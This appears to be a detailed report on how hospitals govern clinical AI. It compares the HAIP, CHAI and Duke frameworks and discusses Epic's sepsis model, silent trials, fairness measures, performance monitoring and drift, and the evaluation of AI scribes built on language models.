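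Most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds of those hospitals test them for accuracy and only half test them for bias, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that Epic's customers train on local data. The new version also uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure, instead of billing codes.

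Wong and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, tested this version at four health systems, using data from 227,091 hospital encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. They compared the sites at the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
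| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure. But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

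The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care when a patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would flag about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there in time. A committee should know that the model does not cover the excluded patients, even though an early warning could do little for someone who already met the sepsis definition within an hour of arrival.

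By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### What silent evaluation adds

Tests on old records can make a model look better than it is. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford built to run its researchers' models inside the live health record. The team tried it out with 12 models that predicted whether a laboratory result would be abnormal, without showing the predictions to clinicians. Hospitals could use such predictions to avoid unnecessary tests.

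The team trained the models on records from 2015 to 2021 and set some records aside for testing. Then, for five weeks in early 2023, each model made a prediction whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test.

All 12 models had a lower AUC on live data than on old records. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. The potassium model dropped from 0.67 to 0.60, which is below the level that caused the dispute over Epic's model. A few of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, and the 12 results are not independent because the models shared many patients. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

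Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes. Patients and practice may have changed since 2021. Some data in the research database may not have been available when the model made its predictions. And the team may have matched some items in the live record imperfectly to those in the database. A longer test on old records would not have revealed the last two, because they arise only when the model is connected to the live system. The researchers recommend using the silent trial's results to make the final decision on deployment.

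Silent evaluation sometimes keeps a tool out of use. One HAIP interviewee described running a model in silent mode and concluding that it was not worth deploying, partly because nobody was going to set up the intervention it was meant to support. The computing can be inexpensive. Stanford's trial cost less than $300 in cloud services, but it also depended on data scientists, engineers and security staff whom a small clinic would not have.

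The silent period is also the last time a hospital can measure the tool's performance without the tool affecting the result. Once a sepsis alert is live, a nurse may respond to a correct alert early enough to prevent the sepsis, and the alert will look false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

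Silent testing is harder when the new tool replaces one already in use. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Such a hospital can still run the new version silently while the old one raises alerts, though those alerts will influence what doctors do.

### Testing with the people who will use it

Silent evaluation cannot show what staff will do with an alert. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a nurse called to a patient at 2 a.m. because the algorithm has raised its third sepsis alert of the shift, although the patient has no fever and seems well. Only a trial with real users can show whether the nurse will examine the patient, call a doctor or ignore the alert.

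Duke's effectiveness evaluation compares the tool's performance and uptake among a small group of users with an existing standard, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. CHAI's checkpoint two is similar but more detailed. Its criteria include whether the hospital has tested users' understanding of the tool's limits, studied how patients and staff experience it, and planned for clinicians who disagree with its output. HAIP's interviewees wanted to involve users before the pilot, and one team had asked nurses where to put the monitors.

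A before-and-after comparison on one ward is weak evidence that a tool helps, for the same reason the Prisma result is weak. Stanford's software can show a model's output for a random selection of patients and withhold it for the rest, which gives a much fairer comparison. None of the three frameworks requires this kind of test. For a high-risk alert with uncertain benefit, a hospital that has the software should seriously consider randomizing.

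### Three ideas of fairness

The frameworks define fairness differently, and a tool could satisfy one definition but not another. HAIP's *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* defines health equity as "the attainment of the optimal health for all people", whatever their race, disability, income, location, preferred language or other circumstances. CHAI's definition of fairness covers both a tool's performance and patients' outcomes.

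The Duke-led 2026 review of ways to reduce bias gives more precise definitions. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in accuracy or calibration between groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or age. Fairness means that clinical decisions do not consistently favour one of these groups over another.

Suppose a sepsis alert is equally accurate for English and Spanish speakers, but Spanish speakers wait longer for treatment because the ward has no interpreter at night. The hospital has not achieved equity in HAIP's sense, even though the alert shows no algorithmic bias.

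Even the narrower idea has several versions. The review lists four common measures:

- **Demographic parity.** The tool flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity.** It catches the same share of the ill patients in each group.
- **Predictive parity.** Its alerts are correct equally often in each group.
- **Calibration within groups.** A predicted risk of 20% means that 20% of such patients have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

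A tool usually cannot satisfy all of these when a condition is more common in one group. Suppose a sepsis alert catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of patients without it, in both groups. If 10% of the first group have sepsis, 40% of the alerts for that group are correct. If 5% of the second group have it, only 24% of their alerts are correct. The alert provides equal opportunity but not predictive parity, and changing one group's threshold to bring it closer to predictive parity would mean it no longer provided equal opportunity. A hospital therefore has to choose which measure matters most. For sepsis, equal opportunity is usually the better choice because a missed case can be fatal.

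### Which groups to test, and what HEAAL adds

HAIP's interviewees recommended validating a model on underserved patients as well as on a large representative sample. One operational leader thought a simple comparison of results by group was probably the one test that an organisation with very few resources should do.

CHAI has a criterion on comparing outcomes across "all relevant socio-demographic subgroups". It also gives examples of people a tool may affect unexpectedly, such as patients who do not speak English, patients without insurance, people with disabilities, and staff at a newly acquired hospital that uses a different record system. These examples are helpful because hospitals tend to test the categories they already record. Wong and colleagues, for instance, analysed age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not language or insurance.

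HEAAL is HAIP's attempt to turn general advice about equity into a procedure. It grew out of a workshop on 15 February 2023 attended by 77 people, including representatives of all ten care organisations then in HAIP. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* reports that all ten had struggled to judge how a new AI tool might affect health inequities, and that no standard procedure existed.

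The procedure covers a tool's whole life and examines five areas: accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency. It lists the data a hospital needs for its steps and the people who should take part. This detail is its main advantage over the eight decision points, which include a check for unequal performance but little guidance on how to do it. HEAAL also assesses fitness for purpose alongside fairness, which should help hospitals catch cases like the spending-based algorithms described earlier, where the fault lay in the choice of what to predict. HAIP describes the testing of HEAAL so far as preliminary and has asked hospitals to try it and report back.

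### Why small groups are hard to test

No testing procedure can precisely measure a tool's performance in a group with too few cases. Michigan's evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model covered four months and 32,642 encounters, but only 32 of the encounters with sepsis involved Asian patients. If the model caught 60% of these cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%, a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. For White patients, with 1,078 cases, the margin would be about three points.

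Suppose the model really caught 60% of cases among White patients and 45% among Asian patients. A conventional statistical test on these numbers would miss the difference more often than not. Michigan would need about 370 cases among Asian patients to measure their figure to within five percentage points. Collecting that many would take nearly four years at the same rate, and Epic might well have replaced the model by then.

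Researchers often combine small groups to get round this, but this hides differences between the groups. Wong and colleagues put American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients together as "other". The American Samoan patient in CHAI's blueprint would be in this category, which included only seven sepsis cases at MetroHealth. Catching or missing one of those cases changes the tool's measured sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

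Wong and colleagues found no major sign that performance varied by age, sex, race or ethnicity after accounting for how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring for the larger groups, but it is only weak evidence that the tool works equally well for the smallest ones.

Pooling results from several hospitals can reduce the margin of error. The four systems together had 198 sepsis cases among Asian patients, which would reduce it to about seven points, and they compared results without sharing patient data. But a pooled figure can hide a problem at one site. A hospital that cannot test the tool on a group of patients should record the result for that group as unknown, not as a pass.

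### Different thresholds for different groups

Some of HAIP's interviewees suggested correcting unequal performance by adjusting the alert threshold according to the disparity. If an alert catches 60% of cases in one group and 45% in another, the hospital lowers the threshold for the second group until it catches 60% there too. That group then gets more false alerts. The idea appeals to hospitals that buy their tools, because they often cannot retrain a vendor's model but can usually change its threshold.

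*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* examined 35 studies of ways to reduce bias, seven of which used this kind of correction, adjusting a model's output group by group. Most of the 35 reported that their method worked, but all of them used past data and none tested a method in real clinical care.

A threshold that depends on race also raises serious objections. Abdelqader and colleagues note that formulas for kidney function, lung function and the risks of childbirth long included corrections for race, many of which disadvantaged Black patients, and that several specialties are now reconsidering them. Such a threshold could repeat the mistake even if the hospital means to help. It could also conflict with the federal rule against discrimination in health care, so the hospital would need legal advice first.

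The practical difficulties are just as great. MetroHealth had no recorded race for 8% of its encounters, and it is unclear which threshold would apply to those patients or to someone of mixed race. A threshold based on 32 cases would largely reflect chance. The measured disparity may also be wrong, because the Sepsis-3 method counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, those cases are missing from the data and the alert appears to work well for that group.

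Adjusting a threshold can also leave the underlying fault uncorrected. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, fail to detect low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. If a sepsis model misses Black patients for this reason, the hospital would do better to look for a more reliable measurement. It should also check whether the gap comes from where patients are treated, since the four health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Setting a threshold for each hospital or ward avoids most objections to using race, and it may narrow the gap if patient groups tend to use different sites.

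## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a tool

HAIP, CHAI and Duke all want hospitals to keep checking a tool for as long as they use it, because a tool that worked well at launch can perform worse later. None of them specifies how large a decline should concern a hospital.

### Technical, operational and outcome monitoring

HAIP's study separates three kinds of monitoring. Technical monitoring tracks the model's performance, including its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and positive predictive value. Operational monitoring checks whether staff still use the tool as intended. Outcome monitoring tracks results, which Kim and colleagues take to include equity, finances, staff satisfaction and patients' health.

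Each kind of monitoring can miss a fault that another would reveal. Suppose more patients start dying of sepsis because night staff have stopped opening the alerts. The technical figures would look fine because the alerts are as accurate as ever, and only a check on use might show the cause.

Interviewees named staff turnover as the biggest difficulty in operational monitoring. New staff need training on every tool, and newly launched tools tend to push older ones out of use. Outcomes are even harder to interpret because a hospital usually introduces an alert together with a treatment protocol and new staff duties, so a fall in deaths may have little to do with the software. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that measuring a model's effect on deaths or readmissions takes a great deal of time, data and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor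 comprehensively.

Stanford Health Care divides monitoring differently, into system integrity, performance and impact, and expects specific action when a system does not work as it should (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). Listing integrity separately is useful because an alert that has stopped running produces no false alarms for nurses to report.

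### What HAIP, CHAI and Duke expect

| | HAIP | CHAI | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | Model performance, use by staff, outcomes | Inputs, outputs, user behaviour and outcomes, with results by patient group | Performance, fairness, impact, data quality and adoption |
| How often | No set interval; practice ranged from continuous to once every three years | No set interval; the hospital justifies its own | The project team recommends an interval for each tool |
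| Who is responsible | Ideally a central group, with clinical, technical and statistical staff jointly accountable | Qualified people named in a governance plan | The project team reports and the committee reviews |
| What triggers a change | Examples, such as a safety problem or a better replacement | Thresholds and responses that the hospital sets in advance | Criteria in the team's monitoring plan |

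A long interval between reviews can let a drop in performance go unnoticed for years. Suppose a hospital has 700 sepsis patients a year and reviews its tools every three years. If its sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% just after a review, the alert will miss 70 more patients a year, or 210 by the next review.

HAIP's interviewees thought it impractical for clinicians to monitor a tool's performance constantly. They suggested periodic reviews, extra checks after events such as the arrival of new equipment, and a way for staff to report problems. CHAI's checklist also covers automatic notifications when performance drifts. These would reduce the work of monitoring, but someone would have to build and maintain them.

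In its blueprint, the Coalition for Health AI argued for deciding in advance how to respond when a tool malfunctions, because a tool that malfunctions in real time can affect many users before a committee meets. The response can stop short of shutting the tool down. For example, a hospital could decide that if the share of correct alerts halves, it will send alerts only to a rapid-response nurse while data scientists look for the cause.

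Responsibility for a tool is harder to settle. According to IHI, some organisations assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but HAIP's interviewees doubted that busy clinicians could act as owners. Shared responsibility can also leave nobody in charge, so a hospital should name one person who can switch the tool off at short notice.

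Duke Health has the best timing of the three. Before launch, when its teams have less reason to defend a tool, they propose criteria for updating or retiring it. But because the teams choose the criteria themselves, a weak plan could set a threshold that the tool would almost never reach.

### Why a successful tool can look worse

An alert's measured performance can fall because the alert is working. Suppose that without early treatment, 100 of every 1,000 patients would go into septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by sepsis. An alert flags 80 of them and 90 other patients. Staff treat everyone it flags, which prevents shock in half of the 80.

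| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who go into shock | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged by the alert | 80 | 40 |
| Alerts not followed by shock | 90 | 130 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

Both measures are much worse, even though the model has not changed and 40 patients have avoided shock. If treatment had prevented shock in all 80 patients, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

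Something like this may happen with real alerts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so. The paper warns that such effects can make a monitoring system report false declines or detect real ones too slowly. An earlier paper, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), makes the related point that the number of true positives in a test on old records doesn't show how many bad outcomes the alerts would have prevented.

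Retraining can turn the misleading figures into a real fault. The new records show many patients with worrying signs who never went into shock, and a model trained on these records may learn that those signs are harmless. It would then stop flagging patients like those the old version helped to save.

None of the three frameworks gives hospitals a way to correct for this. HAIP comes closest, as its interviewees recognised that a hospital often cannot simply retrain a model whose use has changed the care around it, and that patients' outcomes can reveal what performance figures miss. Neither CHAI's 60 criteria for tools in full use nor Duke's Fast Track forms mention the problem, but both cover clinical benefit, which could prompt a committee to question a falling score.

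*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same effect in a model that predicts readmission, where patients with high scores get more follow-up after discharge. Statisticians can partly correct for it with causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, by estimating how the model would have performed without the extra care, but this requires good records of who received treatment and why. Withholding some alerts at random would give a cleaner comparison, though a hospital would struggle to justify that if it believed the alerts saved lives.

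A simpler option for a small hospital is to review the records of flagged patients who never went into shock, using a check like the one on Duke's forms. Reviewers could then separate patients whom staff had treated early from those who had never been in danger. They would have to judge some cases subjectively, but they would be much less likely to retire a useful alert by mistake.

### How long it takes to detect a decline

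Even with undistorted figures, a small hospital may need years to detect a decline. Suppose it compares two periods to find out whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of sepsis cases it needs in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

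The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.1 is the size of the fall.

A hospital with 700 cases a year collects 290 in about five months, but one with 70 a year takes over four years, and twice that if it also has to establish the starting figure. It may well have replaced the tool by then. The smaller hospital can detect a gross failure much sooner, since detecting a fall from 80% to 40% requires only about 20 cases per period, which it collects in three to four months.

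These figures support the blueprint's proposal for central reporting. Ten hospitals with 70 cases a year each would together collect about 290 cases in five months. If the tool's sensitivity fell by ten points, they would miss about 29 extra patients between them in that time. If each hospital monitored alone, each would miss about 29 extra patients before it had enough cases to detect the fall, or about 290 in all.

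But pooling works this well only if the tool gets worse everywhere, as it might after a faulty software update. If one of the ten hospitals changed a laboratory instrument and the tool's sensitivity fell to 70% there alone, the pooled figure would drop only from 80% to 79%. Detecting that drop would take about 25,600 cases per period, which the ten hospitals would need more than 36 years to collect. Pooled monitoring therefore suits faults in shared software, and each hospital still has to monitor for local faults. The hospitals would also have to define sepsis in the same way, or a change in one site's coding could look like a change in the tool.

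There is no obvious place to report a gradual decline in a tool's performance. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of harm from medical devices cannot capture such a decline, because it is not a reportable event. It cites a review of 943 reports on AI devices, which judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. CHAI's 2025 guidance with the Joint Commission counts worsening performance and near misses as patient safety events, according to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy centre at Duke. A hospital that adopted this definition could report a decline through its existing system for safety problems, but other hospitals would learn of it only if the hospital shared the report. One of CHAI's criteria covers sharing recalls and corrective actions in this way.

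### Automated monitoring

*AEGIS* lists drift detection in Duke's framework as "not specified". The criticism is fair for the published forms, which cover performance measures and data quality but include no test for drift. It applies almost as well to the other two frameworks. CHAI wants hospitals to define and justify their drift thresholds but suggests no values, and HAIP's interviewees described drift without proposing a way to detect it.

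Other guidance has the same gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, say monitoring is often manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for worse performance. The distinction is useful because a winter influx of flu patients can change the data without making the model less accurate. They also want tests that need few confirmed diagnoses, since staff have to review records to confirm each one.

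Formal tests also let a hospital control how often it raises a false alarm about the tool. Suppose it tests performance every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. After a few false alarms, staff may ignore the monitoring system, as they do an unreliable sepsis alert.

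*AEGIS* describes a more complete system that judges each new version of a model and raises a separate alarm if the version in use seems to be at risk. The developers tested its drift detector on real data from two hospitals by comparing batches of patients on 34 measures. With 500 patients per batch, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and none from the first. With 200 per batch, it flagged only 11% of the second hospital's batches.

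This is much faster than waiting for sepsis cases. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a hospital with 70 cases a year admits about 1,000 patients and would have a batch of 500 in six months. But the detector finds only changes in the inputs, so it would miss concept drift, a change in what those inputs mean for patients. For example, a new treatment could make the same blood result less dangerous. The developers also used past data and simulations, so they have not shown that the system protects patients in a working hospital.

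A third approach checks individual predictions. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates how uncertain an AI tool is when it looks for bleeding on a brain scan. The clinician gets a signal at the time rather than after a later review. The paper also suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their tools after deployment. This would help small hospitals, which cannot easily do this themselves. But vendors have an interest in favourable results, and they usually cannot see whether nurses respond to the alerts.

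### When to update

A hospital that finds a real decline in a tool's performance still has to choose between repairing the tool and withdrawing it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) explains that a model retrained too often can become unstable and lose what it had learned, while one retrained too rarely becomes out of date. HAIP's interviewees advised first studying users as well as data, because the decline may come from a change in how people work.

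An update can also make a model more accurate but less effective in the hands of the people who use it. CHAI's blueprint warns that an update should not reduce the quality of that collaboration. For example, nurses might know that their sepsis alert is unreliable after surgery and always check those patients themselves. A new version might fix that weakness but start missing sepsis in patients on dialysis, for whom the nurses have learned to trust the alert. Its overall accuracy could rise while more of its errors went unnoticed.

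The hospital therefore needs to know about every update, including those the vendor makes, such as a change to a tool's underlying language model. CHAI's checklist covers recording each version and testing its effects. The Duke Health form for tools in use also covers changes, but mainly how they affect a tool's regulatory status.

### When to withdraw

HAIP's interviewees thought a serious safety problem should lead to withdrawal, even at short notice. Less urgent cases were harder to decide, especially when nobody clearly owned the tool. The Coalition for Health AI's last checklist covers practical details, including whom users should contact, what will replace the tool and what will happen to the patients' data. Planning the replacement matters for a sepsis alert because nurses may have stopped doing the manual checks it replaced. If a hospital switches the alert off without restoring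 those checks, patients could be less safe than before it was introduced.

Few accounts describe a hospital withdrawing a tool because it worked badly. One of the clearest records, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment in a large health system*, reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications at UW Health in Wisconsin. UW Health uses "retirement" only for a tool it no longer needs, not for one removed because of errors or poor performance. By that definition, neither tool was retired because monitoring had found it was failing. The same is true of the pandemic capacity software that some of HAIP's interviewees had retired.

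Hospitals can be slow to replace a tool even when a newer version exists. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model nearly three years after the second came out. CHAI's checklist includes a process for deciding when to switch. A hospital could make this a firm rule by setting a deadline after each new release for either testing the new version or recording why it is keeping the old one.

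## Tools built on large language models

HAIP, CHAI and Duke developed their frameworks around models that output a risk score, but many newer tools write text. These tools use large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of writing and generate text a piece at a time. Hospitals are rapidly adopting one such tool, the AI scribe, which uses a transcript of the visit to draft a note that the clinician corrects and signs.

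The FDA doesn't currently regulate AI scribes as medical devices, according to CHAI's *Ambient AI*, so American hospitals can't rely on device registration as a check. In England, the health service expects any scribe that summarises conversations to have at least the lowest class of device registration.

### What carries over from risk scores

The early decisions hardly change for these tools. A hospital still has to define the problem, choose measures of success, fit the tool into the working day, train staff and name an owner. It also needs clear goals for a scribe, because clinicians tend to like them. Eric Poon of Duke Health said in Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribe Physician Adoption Uneven, as Use Cases Evolve* that "we haven't heard this much positive feedback on technology for a long time". Duke University's registry entry *Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes*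 describes a completed trial that focused on clinician and patient satisfaction. Satisfaction is a reasonable goal, but doctors can be satisfied with a scribe that omits information from their notes.

Tools that draft replies to patients' messages show why hospitals should set the goal first. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. Some still valued the drafts as a starting point or for adding empathy. A hospital would judge the drafts a failure if its goal was to save time, but might not if it wanted warmer replies.

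Local testing applies to these tools too. A UK review warned that using AI scribes in new settings without validation can disrupt workflows and impair decisions, as Medical Economics (2026) reported. Hospitals can't get much help from published research, because another review screened more than 1,400 studies of scribes and found only six with rigorous real-world evidence.

### Judging a note with no single right answer

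The draft form for Duke's first checkpoint mentions hallucinations, but Duke Health still expects teams to define a "baseline truth" and justify any decision thresholds. These requirements work for a sepsis alert, but they are harder to apply to an AI scribe, because it has no alert threshold and two doctors can write different but equally good notes about the same visit.

The result also depends on what the scribe's draft is compared with. If the draft includes a patient's worry about paying for medicine and the doctor's own note leaves it out, that detail would count against the scribe in a comparison with the note but in its favour in a comparison with the recording.

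*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists several types of error: omissions, unsupported additions, distortions and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. Suppose a patient says that penicillin gave her a rash and that her sister has asthma. A scribe could leave out the rash, record the asthma as the patient's own, or add a cough that nobody mentioned. Leaving out the rash could lead to a dangerous prescription, so a count that treats all three errors equally would be misleading.

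Automated scores have a similar weakness. One common type measures how many words a draft shares with a reference text, but "The patient denies chest pain" and "The patient reports chest pain" share four of their five words despite having opposite meanings.

A scribe can also produce different notes from the same conversation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, two medical residents each read 11 scripts to two commercial scribes, which produced 44 draft notes. Repeating the scripts helps reveal this variation, although the residents' voices may account for some of the differences. Replaying one recording would isolate the variation that comes from the software. Finding a rare fault takes many repeats. If a scribe omits an allergy in one run out of 20, a test of ten runs has a 60% chance of missing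 the problem.

### Duke's evaluations

In 2025 Duke researchers also published SCRIBE, a method for evaluating AI scribes that combines human review, automated scores, ratings by language models and simulations of unusual cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Duke proposes evaluation framework for AI scribes as VC dollars pour in* reports that the team tested the method on a scribe it built from Whisper, a speech recognition model, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, using 40 visits about quitting smoking during pregnancy.

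The scribe did well on clarity, completeness and relevance. But the two human reviewers agreed on the quality of the notes only 53% of the time, so a hospital with a single reviewer might be measuring that person's preferences. In the simulations, the scribe entered nonsensical information into the note without comment in 60% of cases and flagged it in 4%. In some other cases, it replaced nonsensical values with plausible ones without alerting the user. That may be the most dangerous response, because a clinician might have noticed the original values.

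The team saved labour by having GPT-4o extract key facts from the transcripts and check whether the notes included them. But GPT-4o had also written notes for the study, and a model may overlook the kinds of error it makes itself. A hospital that copies this method should use a different model for the checking and have people review a sample. Newer models now outperform GPT-4o, so the study's method is more useful than its figures.

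In a second study (*Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework*), Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in Epic's record software that drafts replies to patients. They found the drafts fluent and clear but weaker on coherence and completeness. Automated scores correlated strongly with clinicians' decisions to use a draft. The researchers concluded that the scores could reduce human review but not replace it.

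However, clinicians' behaviour is an imperfect standard for judging drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Researchers often measure how much a clinician changes a draft, but light editing may mean that the draft was good or that the clinician was in a hurry.

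Duke Health's *Duke University Sets New National Standard for Safe, Scalable AI* shows that Pencina, Poon, Bedoya and Economou-Zavlanos co-wrote both studies. All four helped to lead or describe ABCDS Oversight, so the committee has access to better methods than those in its published 2024 forms.

### CHAI's measures and HAIP's questions

CHAI has published the most specific guidance of the three. In December 2025 it issued guides to health advice chatbots, prior authorisation, finding information in patient records and clinical decision support (CHAI, 2025). It added guidance on generative AI for wellness and on scribes in July 2026. CHAI encourages organisations to consult this guidance when they submit or browse products in its registry of model cards.

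CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for scribes gives the kind of figures that its earlier checklists lacked:

| Measure | Reference point |
|---|---|
| Errors in drafts that could cause moderate to severe harm | Well below 3.0 per case before launch |
| Medical terms captured correctly | At least 90%, if the reference transcripts are good |
| Gap in word error rate between groups of speakers | At most 10 percentage points on one measure, 15 on another |
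| Documentation time | About 15%, or 0.9 minutes, less per appointment |
| Notes that a clinician reviews and signs | 100% |

CHAI says that the benchmarks are not universal pass marks and that hospitals should adjust them to local conditions. Some of the benchmarks need correcting first. The two measures of the gap between speakers both cover accent but have different limits, so a scribe with a 12-point gap between two accents would need fixing under one measure and be acceptable under the other.

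Another measure is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, but CHAI compares it with a 26.3% error rate for individual key elements within notes. If a note had ten key elements, each with an independent 26.3% chance of error, about 95% of notes would contain at least one error. A hospital that treated 26.3% as the normal share of faulty notes could wrongly conclude that its scribe was unusually bad.

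The error figures come from *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, which tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits between December 2024 and February 2025. The researchers played recordings of the visits in a quiet room, about a foot from a phone. Current products may make fewer errors, but clinics are noisier than the test room. A study led by the Veterans Health Administration used harder conditions, including accented speech, background noise and masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Six raters scored notes by 11 scribes and three clinicians without knowing who or what had written them. A hospital could run a small version of this study.

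The people who set CHAI's figures were also not fully independent. Two of the researchers behind the five-scribe test, Taylor Anderson and Jeffrey Gold, belonged to CHAI's scribe workgroup. Suki and Nabla, which sell scribes, were among its leaders (CHAI, 2026). Vendors know where their products fail, but they benefit from targets they can meet.

CHAI based the measures mainly on written notes and warns that some may not apply when a scribe produces orders or structured data. This limits their use for AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal. If an agent ordered a blood test and booked a follow-up visit, the hospital would also need to test which actions the agent could take, which needed approval and how quickly staff could reverse a mistake.

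HAIP finished its interviews in January 2023, when hospitals had little experience of generative AI. Its eight decision points still help a hospital organise its choice of a scribe, but they offer no method for scoring notes. The vendor disclosure list HAIP published in 2026 is more useful here. According to Healthcare Innovation, it includes questions about how long a vendor keeps data and what else the vendor does with the data. CHAI reports that some vendors delete audio at once, others keep it for about 90 days, and some never delete transcripts.

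### When the vendor changes the model

An AI scribe may change soon after a hospital approves it, even if its name stays the same. The scribe vendor Abridge, for example, introduced new models for particular specialties in December 2025. Abridge (2026) says it evaluates updates before release, but a vendor's tests can't cover every hospital's patients and templates. CHAI's workgroup also found that vendors update their systems quietly.

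CHAI recommends recording the model version and safety settings for every visit. This would help a hospital trace the cause of a harmful note, but wouldn't show whether a new version was worse. To check, the hospital could keep a fixed set of simulated recordings, run each through the tool several times after an update, and compare the errors with those of the previous version. The hospital would need a contract requiring the vendor to announce changes in advance.

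### Whether a clinician's review is enough

Much of the safety case for AI scribes depends on the clinician who signs the note. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Medical Brief reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against legal claims, also relies on clinicians to supervise and sign off AI output.

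Clinician review is a better safeguard for an AI scribe than for a sepsis alert. The clinician heard the conversation and can correct the note before other staff read it, whereas a doctor who receives a risk score usually can't tell whether the calculation is right.

But reviewing notes takes time, which the scribe was supposed to save. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, said the time saved now goes on reviewing. The simulated visits behind CHAI's error figures lasted 13.4 minutes on average. A scribe saves 0.9 minutes per appointment, so replaying one such recording in full would use up the time saved on about 15 appointments. Clinicians therefore check most notes from memory. They may notice an invented symptom, but nothing on the page alerts them to an omission.

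Even careful review lets errors through. Suppose each draft contains one potentially harmful error, a third of CHAI's reference figure, and a clinician with 20 visits a day catches 90% of these errors. Two errors a day would still enter the record, even though an audit would show that the clinician had signed every note.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, which the health forum HIFA summarised, calls the practice "symbolic reassurance". The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

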